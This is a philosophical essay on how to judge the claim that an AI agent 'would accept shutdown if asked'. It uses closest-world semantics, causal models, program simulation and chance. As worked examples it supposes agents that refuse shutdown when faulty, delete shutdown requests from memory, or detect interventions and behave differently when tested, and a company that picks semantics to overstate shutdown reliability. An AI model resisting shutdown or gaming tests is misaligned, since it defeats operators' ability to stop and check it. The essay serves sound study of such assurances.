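This is a serious objection to Lewis's explanation, but it is less clear that it affects the shutdown claim. To evaluate that claim, we need to add a request that was never made, whereas Elga removes an event that happened. Running a slightly scrambled world backwards seems unlikely to produce an operator typing a request.

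In *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, Kment (2006) proposed a different ordering, in which a fact that two worlds share brings them closer only if it has the same explanation in both. The cooked egg in Elga's world would then not bring that world closer to the actual one, because it does not come from Gretta's cracking it.

Kment's argument involves a lottery machine. A random device sends a signal to one of two other devices, B or C, which then picks the winning ticket at random. The signal goes to B, and ticket 17 wins. Most of the people Kment asked saw no reason to think that 17 would still have won if the signal had gone to C. But a world where C also picks 17 matches the actual world everywhere outside the machine, so Lewis's criteria make it the closest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals* mentions a reply from Francis Fairbairn, who points out that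 this assumes Lewis counted regions where the worlds match after they have separated. I think Lewis's text supports Kment's reading. Lewis rejected the cover-up world because its miracle was too big, and did not say that its later match was irrelevant.

Bennett (1984), in *Counterfactuals and temporal direction*, gave up miracles. He had found Fine's objection independently, and he answered it by taking the worlds most like ours at the time the antecedent is about, then following our laws forwards and backwards from there. Nothing can then stop Nixon's signal. Bennett accepts that the past will differ, perhaps all the way back. He thinks Downing's story seems puzzling only because we are inconsistent about which facts to keep. We keep Jack's anger while ignoring Jim's pride, and then do the reverse. In the worlds most like ours today, Jack is still angry, and Jim has presumably forgotten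 the quarrel.

Elga's egg example may be a problem for Bennett too, since a small change at noon could require a very strange morning before it. But Bennett and Lewis agree about the agent. It has no fault and no task at noon in w0, so it has neither in the worlds most like w0 at noon, and it accepts in those worlds.

Bennett also describes a problem of John Pollock's that matters more for shutdown. A man leaves his coat in a cloakroom overnight, and it is still there at noon the next day. Lewis's account implies that if the coat had been gone by noon, it would have been stolen that morning, because a world with a later theft matches ours for longer. This holds even if a theft during the night was just as likely. In the same way, w1 is closest because a change of mind takes less time to develop than a fault, regardless of which more often leads to a request.

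### Four orderings, three verdicts

Suppose nearly every shutdown request at this company follows a fault. If we backtrack to the most likely reason for a request, w2 is closest and "it would accept if asked" is false. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) gives a formal account of such reasoning, in which the causal laws stay the same and the background conditions change as little as possible. There are usually several ways to change those conditions. In one of the paper's examples, three simple explanations of the same supposed event lead to three different outcomes. So even after we decide to backtrack, going to the most likely reason is a further choice.

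According to *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025), we can prevent backtracking just by requiring that a suitable set of variables keep their actual values. For example, if we require that the agent has no fault, as in w0, we can no longer choose w2.

We could also rank worlds only by how well they match the agent's evidence, meaning everything it has read before the request arrives. This would make sense if we wanted to know what the agent does in situations it can't tell apart from the present one. The agent has read about its task in w3 and w4, so they are further away. But w1 and w2 tie, because the fault shows up only on the dashboard. The agent accepts in w1 and refuses in w2, so the claim is false on Lewis's account and indeterminate on Stalnaker's. If the agent could read the dashboard, w1 would be closest and the claim would be true.

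Machine-learning researchers have measured closeness by how much a system's inputs change. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed explaining an automated decision by finding the smallest such change that would have altered it, which they describe as finding the "closest possible world". For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that it would have offered her the loan if her income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000.

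*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) makes the connection with Stalnaker and Lewis precise by treating each possible input as a world and defining the distance between two inputs as the number of features on which they differ. In the paper's example, a classifier outputs 1 if the third feature is present or if the first two both are, and outputs 0 when only the first is present. For that last input, "If the second or third feature had been present, the output would have been 1" is true, because the output is 1 at both of the closest inputs where the antecedent holds.

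One way to compare texts is edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024) lists it among the measures researchers have used. Suppose the operator writes "Routine maintenance is starting. Please shut down." in w1 and "Shut down now." in w2. Counting in words, w1 is seven insertions from w0 and w2 is three. Worlds w3 and w4 are much further because their text includes a long task. So w2 is closest and the claim is false. The fault doesn't affect the distance because it isn't part of the text. If the operator in w1 had written only "Shut down", w1 would have been closest and the claim true.

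| Ordering | Closest world with a request | "It would accept if asked" | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late divergence, past held fixed | w1 | True | w1 departs from w0 only a minute before noon |
| Backtracking to the likeliest reason | w2 | False | Most requests at this company follow a fault |
| Matching the agent's evidence | w1 and w2 tie | False (Lewis) or indeterminate (Stalnaker) | The agent has read the same things in both |
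| Edit distance on the agent's input | w2 | False | The request in w2 is the shortest |

Edit distance is the hardest of these to defend because different ways of measuring it can pick different closest worlds. In their research on counterfactual explanations, Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score, then asked what changes would have given particular students an average prediction. For a student with a grade-point average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39, one distance measure lowered the grade-point average to 1.5 and the exam score to 38.4. Another left the grade-point average unchanged and lowered the exam score to 34.

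The first measure also gave other students grade-point averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Race was coded as 0 or 1, but until the researchers restricted it, the search returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0. An input can therefore be very close to the actual one without describing anything that could happen. Later work has not settled on a single measure. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that some methods change as few features as possible while others keep the total change small, and that different distance measures can produce different explanations.

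### The requests that matter most are remote

"It would accept if asked" is usually understood in terms of late divergence, which makes the claim true. On this reading, the closest request is one that an operator makes for hardly any reason. But people most need an agent to accept shutdown when something has gone wrong, such as when it has a fault or someone is misusing a stolen password. Such problems usually take time to develop, so the worlds that contain them depart from ours early and count as remote.

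The claim "it would accept if asked" could therefore be true of an agent on every day without a fault, even if the agent refused every request prompted by a fault. The claim would become false when a fault occurred, which is when someone would need it to be true.

One response is to strengthen the antecedent. "If an operator asked because of a fault, the agent would accept" is false, which is what the operators needed to know. But the bias towards late divergence remains, because the closest worlds with a fault are those where it appeared late. A claim strengthened this way could be true because the agent would accept after a fault that began at 11:58, even if it would refuse after a fault had been corrupting its memory since 9:00. Adding more detail to the antecedent helps, but only with failures that somebody has imagined.

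Another response is to choose the ordering according to the purpose of the claim, as people already do in ordinary conversation. Kment repeats Jackson's example of Frank, who is on the tenth floor of a building with no safety net below. It seems true that he would get badly hurt if he jumped. Frank replies that he is sensible and would only jump if there were a net, so he would be fine. We should ignore his reply when deciding whether to keep the window locked, but it is relevant if we see him jump and want to work out what must have happened. Von Kügelgen and colleagues likewise think that the two kinds of reasoning suit different tasks, and quote the philosopher James Woodward on the importance of backtracking in diagnosis. An engineer about to send the agent a request should hold the past fixed, while a manager deciding whether to rely on shutdown in emergencies should ask what would lead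 to a request, and look at w2.

The last response is to name the worlds, as in "in every world in set S where an operator asks, the agent accepts." This is true if S contains w1 and w4, and false if it also contains w2 or w3. Esteves defines a version that uses distance, on which a statement is stable to degree ε if it is true in every world within ε of ours. The material conditional "if an operator asks, the agent accepts" is stable to degree 1/8, which covers only w0 and w1, but not to degree 1/4, which also covers w3. A radius is a crude way to choose S, because it can't include w2 without including everything closer.

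Another option is to avoid ranking different kinds of trouble against each other. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (2025) allows similarity relations that don't compare every pair of worlds, so worlds can form separate chains. Suppose maintenance worlds are on one chain and fault worlds on another. Under the version of Lewis's truth condition that the paper starts from, "it would accept" could be true because of the maintenance chain alone. The paper therefore introduces a "Universal Would" operator, which requires the claim to hold on every chain. With this operator, the agent's refusal in w2 makes the claim false, however remote w2 is.

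A claim about a stated set is a strict conditional. Strict conditionals are too demanding for ordinary conversation, but they suit safety claims because whoever makes the claim has to find the exceptions and exclude them openly. Stating the set doesn't solve the problem of unforeseen failures, but it is the best of the three responses for someone who has to rely on the claim, because they can read the list and object if something is missing.

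### Whether the claimant can choose the answer

A sceptic could say that being able to choose which worlds count as closest makes the claim worthless. From the same facts about the agent, a company can use late divergence to report that the agent would accept shutdown, and a competitor can use backtracking to report that it would not.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, describe a similar problem with credit decisions. One lender's distance measure might treat $5,000 of extra income as equivalent to another year in the same job, while a competitor with different training data might equate that year with $10,000. The two lenders might then give the same applicant different explanations. Barocas and colleagues warn that choosing the measure gives lenders power they can use for their own benefit.

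Lewis's method rules out any ordering that gives the wrong truth value to an undisputed counterfactual, such as "if an operator had sent a request at noon, the message log would contain it". Everyday resemblance fails because a log without the request is more like the actual log. Edit distance on the agent's input also fails, because it doesn't take the log into account. A company therefore can't adopt either of them just because it likes the result. The sceptic is still partly right, because late divergence and backtracking both pass, and each is appropriate in some conversations.

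An argument must also use the same ordering throughout. Suppose the company argues that operators would only ask because of a fault, that the agent would accept if they asked, and that it would therefore accept a request prompted by a fault. This argument is valid on Lewis's semantics, because if the closest worlds with a request all contain both a fault and an acceptance, then so do the closest worlds with a request and a fault. But no ordering in the table makes both premises true. The first is true if we backtrack, but then the agent would refuse. The second is true if we hold the past fixed, but then a request would not mean there was a fault. The company has switched orderings between premises, which is the mistake Bennett found in Downing's story.

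If the people who will rely on the claim choose the ordering or list the worlds before anyone knows how the agent behaves in them, the company can't pick whichever gives the best result. Operators who want to use shutdown as an emergency measure would put w2 on the list, and this agent would fail.

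## Comparing closest worlds with interventions in a causal model

A causal model lets us judge a shutdown claim without first ranking worlds by similarity. We write down how the relevant facts depend on one another, change the request directly, and work out what follows. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed this method, thinks it makes Lewis's small miracles unnecessary. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he allows that one may read similarity into his account "as an afterthought", but denies that it is basic.

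### A model of the agent

Von Kügelgen and colleagues follow Pearl in giving a structural causal model three parts: background variables, which get their values from factors outside the model; other variables, which get their values from within it; and an equation for each of these other variables that gives its value in terms of its direct causes. A model is recursive if no variable depends on itself, even indirectly, and in that case the values of the background variables determine the values of all the others.

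The agent needs three variables, each of which is 1 for yes and 0 for no: F (it has a fault), R (an operator asks it to shut down) and A (it accepts). In a simple deterministic version, the equations are:

- F := U, where the background variable U stands for whatever causes faults
- R := F, so operators ask exactly when there is a fault
- A := 1 if R = 1 and F = 0, and otherwise A := 0

The sign ":=" shows that the dependence runs one way. A fault leads to a request, but a request doesn't lead to a fault.

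Today U is 0, so F, R and A are all 0, as in w0. To find out what would happen if an operator asked, we replace the equation for R with R := 1 and leave the others unchanged. Pearl writes this intervention as do(R=1). F is still 0, so A becomes 1 and the agent accepts, as in w1. If we backtrack instead, we keep R := F, so R can be 1 only if F is 1. A is then 0 and the agent refuses, as in w2.

An intervention is like one of Lewis's small miracles, since both separate the request from its usual causes and leave earlier facts as they were. But Lewis had to weigh miracles against how much of history matches to show that w1 is closer than w2, while in a causal model it is enough to delete an equation.

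The method also handles the claims about unfinished tasks. We add T (a task is unfinished) and P (the operator says that shutdown has priority), both 0 today, and let A be 1 when R = 1, F = 0 and either T = 0 or P = 1. Setting R to 1 gives acceptance, setting R and T to 1 gives refusal, and setting R, T and P to 1 gives acceptance. These verdicts are the same as before, but we don't have to decide whether w3 is closer than w4, because P stays at 0 unless we change it.

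### Four figures for the same agent

Real operators and agents are less regular than this. Suppose the agent has a fault on 2% of days. Operators ask it to shut down on 90% of the days with a fault and 1% of the days without one. It accepts 40% of requests when it has a fault and 99% when it doesn't.

Over 10,000 days, about 200 will have a fault. On those days operators make 180 requests, and the agent accepts 72. On the other 9,800 days they make 98 requests, and it accepts 97. The company's logs will therefore show 169 acceptances out of 278 requests, or 60.8%.

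Now suppose that operators make the request every day, whether or not the agent has a fault. The agent accepts on 80 of the 200 days with a fault and 9,702 of the others, or 97.8% of all days, which is the probability of acceptance under do(R=1). This is much higher than the figure from the logs because requests no longer occur mainly on days when the agent has a fault.

Neither figure is about today in particular. For that, Pearl has a procedure with three steps:

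1. Abduction: use what we know about today to update the probabilities of the background conditions.
2. Action: set R to 1, deleting its usual equation.
3. Prediction: work out the probability of A in the altered model.

If we know that the agent has no fault today, the first step reduces the probability of a fault to 0 and the last step gives 99%. If we know only that nobody has made a request, we can infer that a fault is unlikely, because a fault would probably have led to a request. Only 20 of the 9,722 days without a request have a fault, so the answer is 98.9%.

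| Acceptance | What it is conditional on | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60.8% | An operator asked, for the usual reasons | How often do our requests succeed? |
| 97.8% | R set to 1 on a day chosen at random | How often would unannounced drills succeed? |
| 98.9% | Nobody asked today, then R set to 1 | Would it have accepted today, if we can't see whether it has a fault? |
| 99% | No fault and no request today, then R set to 1 | Would it have accepted today, given that it has no fault? |

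The last row is closest to what people usually mean by "it would accept if asked". This leaves open whether a 99% chance is enough to make that sentence true. The first row is more useful to a manager who wants to know how often shutdown will work in practice, because about 65% of the requests at this company come on days with a fault. The figure for an emergency is 40%, which is not in any of the four rows.

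Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that reasoning about interventions needs data or assumptions that observation does not, and that counterfactual reasoning needs more still. The company can calculate 60.8% from its logs. To get 97.8% without running any drills, it also has to know about the faults and assume that nothing else influences both requests and acceptance.

### How far the two logics agree

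In 1998 David Galles and Pearl claimed that recursive causal models place no restrictions on counterfactuals beyond those of Lewis's theory. Halpern (2011), in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, showed that this needs correcting. Galles and Pearl had based their claim on a comparison of axioms, of which three matter most:

- **Effectiveness:** if we set a variable to a value, it has that value.
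- **Composition:** if setting X would make both W and Y true, then setting X and W together would also make Y true.
- **Reversibility:** if setting X and W would make Y true, and setting X and Y would make W true, then setting X alone would make Y true.

Closest-world accounts satisfy the first two properties but not reversibility. We can apply Halpern's abstract counterexample to the agent. Suppose that in the closest world with a request, the agent neither saves its work nor shuts down, and in the next closest it does both. Then if an operator asked and the agent saved its work, it would shut down, and if an operator asked and the agent shut down, it would have saved its work. Reversibility would imply that the agent would shut down if an operator asked, but it doesn't shut down in the closest world with a request.

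Lewis's formal conditions permit this ordering, but no recursive causal model can reproduce it. Either saving or shutting down must come first in the causal order, and setting the later variable can't change the earlier one. Recursive causal models therefore add a restriction beyond Lewis's conditions, contrary to what Galles and Pearl claimed.

Pearl told Halpern that he had meant "recursive" to limit the closest-world structures as well. Nobody had defined such a limit, so Halpern did. A recursive closest-world structure includes a world for every combination of values, and it has no ties. Its variables can also be ordered so that supposing something about a later variable never changes an earlier one. Halpern proved that the same sentences are valid in these structures as in recursive causal models, provided that every antecedent is a list of variable settings. So Pearl's claim is right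 in a sense, although the 1998 argument doesn't establish it.

The ban on ties is Stalnaker's uniqueness assumption, and the condition on the order of the variables rules out backtracking. Anyone who uses a deterministic recursive model of the agent therefore makes two decisions about closeness, possibly good ones, by siding with Stalnaker against Lewis on ties and holding the past fixed.

However, a causal model doesn't settle the whole ordering of worlds. *Causality Without Causal Models* notes that many closest-world structures can correspond to the same recursive model, because the equations don't determine which worlds are closest for antecedents outside the model's vocabulary. For example, the model with F, R and A doesn't determine whether a world with a request at noon is closer than one with a request a minute later.

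### Agents that depend on each other

Models with cycles, where variables depend on each other in a loop, can break the connection with closest worlds altogether. Suppose three agents monitor one another under these rules:

- Agent 1 shuts down exactly when agent 3 has and agent 2 hasn't.
- Agent 2 shuts down exactly when agent 1 has and agent 3 hasn't.
- Agent 3 shuts down exactly when agent 2 has and agent 1 hasn't.

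If nobody intervenes, all three agents keep running. If we force agent 1 to shut down, agent 2 also shuts down and agent 3 keeps running. If we force agent 2 to shut down, agent 3 also shuts down and agent 1 keeps running. If we force agent 3 to shut down, agent 1 also shuts down and agent 2 keeps running. The equations have exactly one solution in each of these four cases.

No ordering of worlds makes all three of these counterfactuals true. Consider a closest world where at least one agent shuts down. If agent 1 shuts down in it, it is also a closest world where agent 1 shuts down, so agent 2 shuts down in it and agent 3 doesn't. But then it is also a closest world where agent 2 shuts down, so agent 3 must shut down in it, which is a contradiction. Starting with agent 2 or 3 leads to the same kind of contradiction.

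The equations come from Halpern, whose example has no agents. They show where Galles and Pearl's argument went wrong. Galles and Pearl set aside an axiom about antecedents containing "or" because their language had no such antecedents. But proving that the three counterfactuals are inconsistent on a closest-world account requires considering a world where agent 1 *or* 2 *or* 3 shuts down, even though none of the three sentences contains "or".

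It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Halpern knows of no interesting real situation that needs a cyclic model whose equations always have a single solution, and suspects that such models represent causation poorly. Real monitoring agents check each other at particular moments, so a model with a separate variable for each agent at each moment has no loop and is recursive.

Reversibility can fail in cyclic models that have several solutions. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists reversibility, along with composition and effectiveness, as a property of all structural causal models. This is correct under Pearl's definition, which requires the equations to have a single solution, but not under Halpern's broader definition.

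### "Or" and nested "if"

Pearl's method defines how to set R to 1, but not how to make "R = 1 or T = 1" true. *Interventionist counterfactuals* (Briggs 2012) extends the method to antecedents like this. On this account, a conditional with the antecedent "A or B" is true only if its consequent holds after every intervention that makes A true, B true, or both.

Closest-world accounts and Briggs's account disagree about the assurance "if an operator asked, with or without a task unfinished, the agent would accept." On a closest-world account, "with or without a task unfinished" adds nothing, because every request is one or the other. The closest request is in w1, where the agent accepts, so the assurance is true. On Briggs's account, we have to try both settings of T, and the agent refuses when T is 1, so the assurance is false. Most people who relied on the assurance would surely expect it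 to cover both cases. But on Briggs's account, replacing an antecedent with a logically equivalent one can change whether the claim is true, since "if an operator asked, the agent would accept" is still true.

There is some experimental support for allowing a counterfactual's truth value to change when its antecedent is replaced with a logically equivalent one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study by Ciardelli, Zhang and Champollion in which a light is on when two switches are in the same position, and both switches are currently up. People were much more willing to accept "if switch A or switch B were down, the light would be off" than "if switch A and switch B weren't both up, the light would be off", although the two antecedents are equivalent. But the effect may depend on the exact phrasing.

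Briggs's rule also gives an awkward result in an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from McKay and van Inwagen. It sounds true that Spain would have joined the Axis if it had joined either the Allies or the Axis, but the rule then implies that Spain would have joined the Axis if it had joined the Allies. Lassiter argues in *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals* that interventionists face a more general problem, because the antecedent often gives too little information to pick out an intervention. Rosella and Sprenger (2022) extend the approach to probabilities in *Causal Modeling Semantics for Counterfactuals with Disjunctive Antecedents*.

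Briggs also found that modus ponens, the inference from "if A, then C" and A to C, can fail when C is itself a conditional. Suppose today went as in w2, with a fault, a request and a refusal, and that the deterministic equations hold. To evaluate "if an operator had asked, then if there had been no fault, the agent would have accepted," we first set R to 1. This changes no values, because R was already 1, but it deletes the equation R := F. When we then set F to 0, R stays at 1 and the agent accepts, so the sentence is true.

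An operator did ask, so by modus ponens, the agent would have accepted if there had been no fault. But if we evaluate that claim directly, setting F to 0 also makes R 0, because operators ask only when there is a fault. Nobody would have asked, so the agent would not have accepted anything.

On Stalnaker's and Lewis's accounts, supposing something that is already true changes nothing, because the actual world is closer to itself than any other world is. On Briggs's account, such a supposition can change the causal model's equations even though the facts stay the same. *Interventionist counterfactuals and the nearness of worlds* considers giving up nearness for this reason, and argues for a revised version of a semantics that Vann McGee proposed in 1985. For a shutdown claim, a simpler remedy is to put both suppositions into one antecedent, as in "if an operator had asked and there had been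 no fault."

### Backtracking with the equations intact

Interventions give the wrong answer to some ordinary questions. In an example from Eric Hiddleston, lighting a cannon causes a flash and a bang at the same time. If the cannon is unlit, it still seems true that if there had been a flash, there would have been a bang. But if we intervene to produce a flash, the cannon stays unlit, so there is no bang. An operator might also say "if the dashboard had shown a fault, the agent would have refused a request," meaning that the fault would have been real. Intervening on the dashboard would produce a false alarm, and the agent would accept the request.

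Such cases call for the backtracking method of von Kügelgen and colleagues, which changes the background conditions but not the equations. To decide which changes count as close, the method needs a probability distribution over the alternatives to the actual conditions. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest several distributions, including some based on a distance, and leave the choice to the user.

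One extreme option is to ignore what actually happened and use the ordinary probabilities of the background conditions. For the agent, this gives 60.8%, the figure from the logs. Another option, credited to Lucas and Kemp, is to let each background variable keep its actual value with probability s and otherwise draw a new value at random. Suppose separate background variables determine whether there is a fault, whether an operator would ask if there were one, and whether she would ask if there weren't. The answer is then between 60.8% and 61.1% for every s below 1. Even a high s doesn't bring it close to 99%, although there is actually no fault today, because something has to change to produce a request. However rare changes are, the request is still almost twice as likely to come from a new fault as from an operator asking without one.

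Backtracking sometimes gives no answer. In the deterministic model, no background conditions lead to a request without a fault, so we can't use backtracking to find out how the agent would respond to a routine request. Backtracking also doesn't reveal what causes what. Von Kügelgen and colleagues describe three models: in the first, X causes Y; in the second, Y causes X; and in the third, another factor causes both. If X and Y always have the same value, all three models give the same backtracking answers. An operator who wants to know what effect her own request would have therefore needs an intervention.

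People's judgments seem to follow this division. In experiments that von Kügelgen and colleagues cite, people were more likely to backtrack when the question drew attention to the causes of the supposed event. Most did not backtrack when asked directly about the event's effects, and "Would it accept if asked?" is a question of that kind.

### When the model is the program itself

An AI system is a program, so for part of the problem we can change the program and run it instead of writing equations. Ibeling and Icard (2018), in *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models*, built a semantics for conditionals on this idea. To intervene, we set some of the program's variables to chosen values and keep the program from overwriting them. A conditional is true if its consequent holds at the end of every run that halts. They intend the semantics to cover neural networks that we can use only as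 black boxes, since we can still control the input and read the output.

The phrase "every run that ends" can make a shutdown claim true when it shouldn't be. Suppose an agent ignores all requests and runs forever. No run ends, so "if asked, it would accept" is true for lack of a counterexample. Ibeling and Icard have a second operator that requires at least one run to end with the consequent true. This is the operator to use for shutdown claims about programs without randomness. They also prove that no general procedure can decide whether such a claim is true of an arbitrary program. This matters less for an agent with a time limit, because we can run it until the limit.

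Composition fails for programs, although closest-world accounts and structural equations both guarantee it. In Ibeling and Icard's example, Bea and Cam would each help Alf if he were in trouble, but neither wants to help if the other is already on the way. If Alf were in trouble, each would check once, see nobody, and set off, so both would go. But if Alf were in trouble and we held fixed from the start that Bea was going, Cam would see her and stay home.

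The same thing could happen with two supervising processes that each stop an agent unless the other is already doing so. If a request arrived, both would act. It doesn't follow that if a request arrived and the first was acting, the second would act too, so an engineer could wrongly conclude that she has a backup. Ibeling and Icard acknowledge that using separate variables for different times removes the problem, but point out that we often don't know enough about a program's internal timing to do this.

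Sending a request also differs from fixing the request variable for the whole run. Suppose an agent deletes shutdown requests from its memory before acting on them. If an operator sends a request in the normal way, the agent deletes it and keeps running. If we fix the variable, the agent can't delete the request and may shut down. Shutting down in that case doesn't show that the agent would accept a request sent in the normal way.

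Worse, a program can detect an intervention that holds a variable fixed. Ibeling and Icard use this in one of their proofs, where the program tries to change a variable and checks whether the change worked. If it didn't, an intervention must be holding the variable fixed, and the program can then behave differently. Changing the input once and letting the program run is therefore a better model of an ordinary request. *Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models* (Ibeling, 2018) extends the framework to programs that make random choices.

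We can learn how A depends on its inputs by running the program, but not why operators make requests or how often the machine it runs on develops faults. We still need equations about the world outside the program to answer those questions.

### What the modeller still has to supply

The main advantage of a causal model is that people can check its parts separately. If a company and its competitor disagree about whether faults make the agent more likely to refuse, they can look at the logs or run an experiment. They may have nothing to investigate if they disagree about which world is closest.

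But the answer depends on which variables the modeller includes. If she leaves out F, R is the only cause of A in her model, and she will estimate the effect of a request from the logs as 60.8% instead of the correct 97.8%. Leaving out T can lead to an equally serious overestimate. If 1% of the requests on days without a fault arrive in the middle of a task, the agent could refuse all of them and still accept 99% overall.

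A more basic difficulty is that the logs do not determine the agent's equation. In the deterministic version, operators ask exactly when there is a fault, so every logged day has either no fault and no request, or a fault, a request and a refusal. An equation on which the agent always refuses would fit these logs just as well as the one we chose, but then do(R=1) would give refusal today. The verdict of acceptance depends on what the equation gives for a request without a fault, which nobody has observed.

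Philosophers disagree about what such an equation means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock treat it as a basic counterfactual, while Pearl treats it as a mechanism or law. On the first view, the equation for A already includes the claim that the agent would accept if an operator asked and it had no fault, so deriving that claim from the model is no evidence for it. On Pearl's view, the equation describes how the agent works, but someone still has to check whether the description is right. At a company where operators ask only after a fault, the obvious test is to send the agent a request when it has no fault.

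## Judging the claim when the system answers at random

So far we have stipulated that the agent accepts in w1. A real agent built on a language model is less predictable, because the model usually picks its words at random. A sampler draws each token according to the probabilities the neural network computes (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024, *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*). A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. At temperature 0, the same text gets at least approximately the same reply every time. At higher settings, an operator could send the same request twice in identical circumstances and get one acceptance and one refusal.

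Suppose the agent has a 99% chance of accepting on a day without a fault, as in the last row of the causal model's table. Then there is another world, w1′, that is exactly like w1 until the sampler draws the agent's reply, which in w1′ is a refusal.

### Would and might

Lewis's criteria give us no reason to rank w1 as closer to w0 than its twin is. Both worlds depart from w0 at 11:59, when the operator changes her mind. Neither needs a further miracle, since an outcome with a 1% chance breaks no law. After the draw, both match w0 only approximately, and Lewis gave approximate match little or no weight.

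If the difference between the world where the agent accepts and the world where it refuses has no weight in judging closeness, the two worlds tie. The agent might then refuse, so on Lewis's definition of "might" it is false that the agent would accept. This holds even if the chance of refusal is one in a billion.

If approximate match has a little weight, the result is worse. The agent keeps running all afternoon in w1′, as it does in w0, so w1′ is closer. The claim that the agent would refuse is then true, although the agent has a 99% chance of accepting. Hájek, in *Most Counterfactuals are False*, makes this objection with a coin wired to a doomsday machine that destroys the world if the coin lands tails. The heads world is more like ours, but we shouldn't conclude that the coin would land heads if someone tossed it. In *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* he goes further and questions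 both the "most" and the "similar" in "most similar worlds".

### Hájek's scepticism

Hájek thinks "it would accept" is false, along with most of the counterfactuals people utter. His slogan is "chanciness undermines wouldiness". On his view, if a coin has any chance of landing tails, it is false that it would land heads if tossed. Quantum mechanics gives a tiny chance to bizarre outcomes, including a person jumping and not coming down. So "if I were to jump, I would come down" is false too, though Hájek allows that it is usually fine to say. Combined with the simple conditional analysis, his view would mean that hardly any glass is fragile.

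Hájek has a good argument against the obvious reply that a 0.99 chance of acceptance is enough to make "it would accept" true. We can apply it to the agent by supposing that 0.99 is enough and asking what would happen if operators sent many independent requests.

| Requests | Chance that it accepts all of them | Chance of at least one refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
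| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.99996 |

If operators sent 1,000 requests, the agent would accept the first, because the chance of that is 0.99. The same reasoning applies to each of the others, so it would accept all 1,000. But the chance of at least one refusal is well above 0.99, so it would also refuse at least one. Raising the threshold doesn't avoid this contradiction, because we can always suppose more requests. Hájek's own example is a coin with a 0.999999 chance of heads. The chance that it lands heads on all of 100 million tosses is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

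The argument combines separate "would" claims into one, a step Hájek calls agglomeration. Both Lewis's and Stalnaker's logics allow it, and it is hard to see how we could do without it. So a high chance is not enough to make a "would" claim true, though this doesn't show that a small chance of failure makes the claim false.

Hájek's second argument doesn't depend on chance, so it also applies to computers, whose "random" numbers usually come from a deterministic program. He imagines a thin glass with one tough spot on its base. He says it is false that the glass would break if struck, because the blow might land on that spot. The condition "if an operator asked" is just as unspecific. It leaves open the millisecond in which the request arrives, and that may determine which random numbers the agent gets. A similarity ordering that ignores tiny differences in timing leaves the worlds with different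 arrival times tied.

Boylan, in *Counterfactual Skepticism is (Just) Skepticism*, argues that Hájek's view leads to more skepticism than he admits. Suppose you see a plate slip from a woman's hand but can't tell which hand. You know the plate will smash, so you know that either she didn't drop it with her left hand or it will smash. You can conclude that if she dropped it with her left hand, it will smash. But there is a tiny chance that it won't. If chance undermines "would", it seems to undermine this conditional in the same way. Then you can't know the conditional, and you didn't know that the plate would smash either. By the same reasoning, we would know very little about the future.

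This reply is strong for plates but weaker for the agent, because few people would claim to *know* that an agent with a 1% chance of refusing will accept tomorrow's request.

### Quasi-miracles, excluded middle and stated chances

Lewis tried to save ordinary counterfactuals with quasi-miracles, which break no law but involve such a remarkable coincidence that a world containing one counts as less similar to ours. Hájek objects that what is remarkable depends on what people find surprising. He adds that if 100 heads in a row is a quasi-miracle, then it would never happen however many times people tossed a coin 100 times, which would itself be remarkable. We needn't settle this for the shutdown claim, because one refusal with a 1% chance is not remarkable. At most, quasi-miracles let us say that the agent would not refuse 1,000 independent requests in a row.

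Stalnaker's account keeps conditional excluded middle (either the agent would accept or it would refuse), so the tie between w1 and w1′ leaves "it would accept" indeterminate, not false. Hájek thinks such claims are false. He borrows a story of Stalnaker's in which someone runs off with a coin before it is tossed, and Tweedledee and Tweedledum argue about how it would have landed. Stalnaker thinks neither of them is right, but Hájek thinks both are wrong. He argues that the coin plainly might have landed tails, so "it would have landed heads" is plainly false.

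Hájek's argument assumes that "it would land heads" and "it might land tails" can't both be true. The two do sound bad together, but Mandelkern (2018) argues in *Talking About Worlds* that our judgments of probability are evidence against Lewis's version of this assumption, on which each sentence is equivalent to the denial of the other. Mark is holding a fair coin and doesn't flip it. Mandelkern reports that most people give "if Mark had flipped the coin, it would have landed heads" a 0.5 chance of being true, and "it might have landed tails" a chance near 1. If one sentence were the denial of the other, the two probabilities would have to add up to 1. They add up to almost 1.5 for the coin and almost 2 for the agent.

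By contrast, the figures for "would have landed heads" and "would have landed tails" add up to 1, as excluded middle predicts, even with a weighted coin. If the coin favours heads by 2 to 1, they are 2/3 and 1/3. One could object that people are judging a different sentence, "if Mark had flipped the coin, there would have been a 0.5 chance of heads". Mandelkern answers that the question was how likely it is that what the speaker said is true, and that it would be strange if people couldn't think about that at all.

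This approach also offers a solution to the puzzle about 1,000 requests. A 0.99 chance of acceptance makes "it would accept the first request" 99% likely to be true, but doesn't guarantee that it is true. The same goes for each of the other requests, so there is no contradiction in "it would accept all of them" having a probability of only 0.00004.

If the claim is indeterminate, it is hard to say what the 99% is a probability of. Mandelkern admits that such figures fit better with John Hawthorne's view that one of the two claims is true, though perhaps nobody can know which. Hawthorne's view requires accepting that there is a fact about how an agent would have answered a request it never received, even when nothing about the agent or the laws of nature settles the matter. Hájek finds such a fact mysterious, and an operator could not use it.

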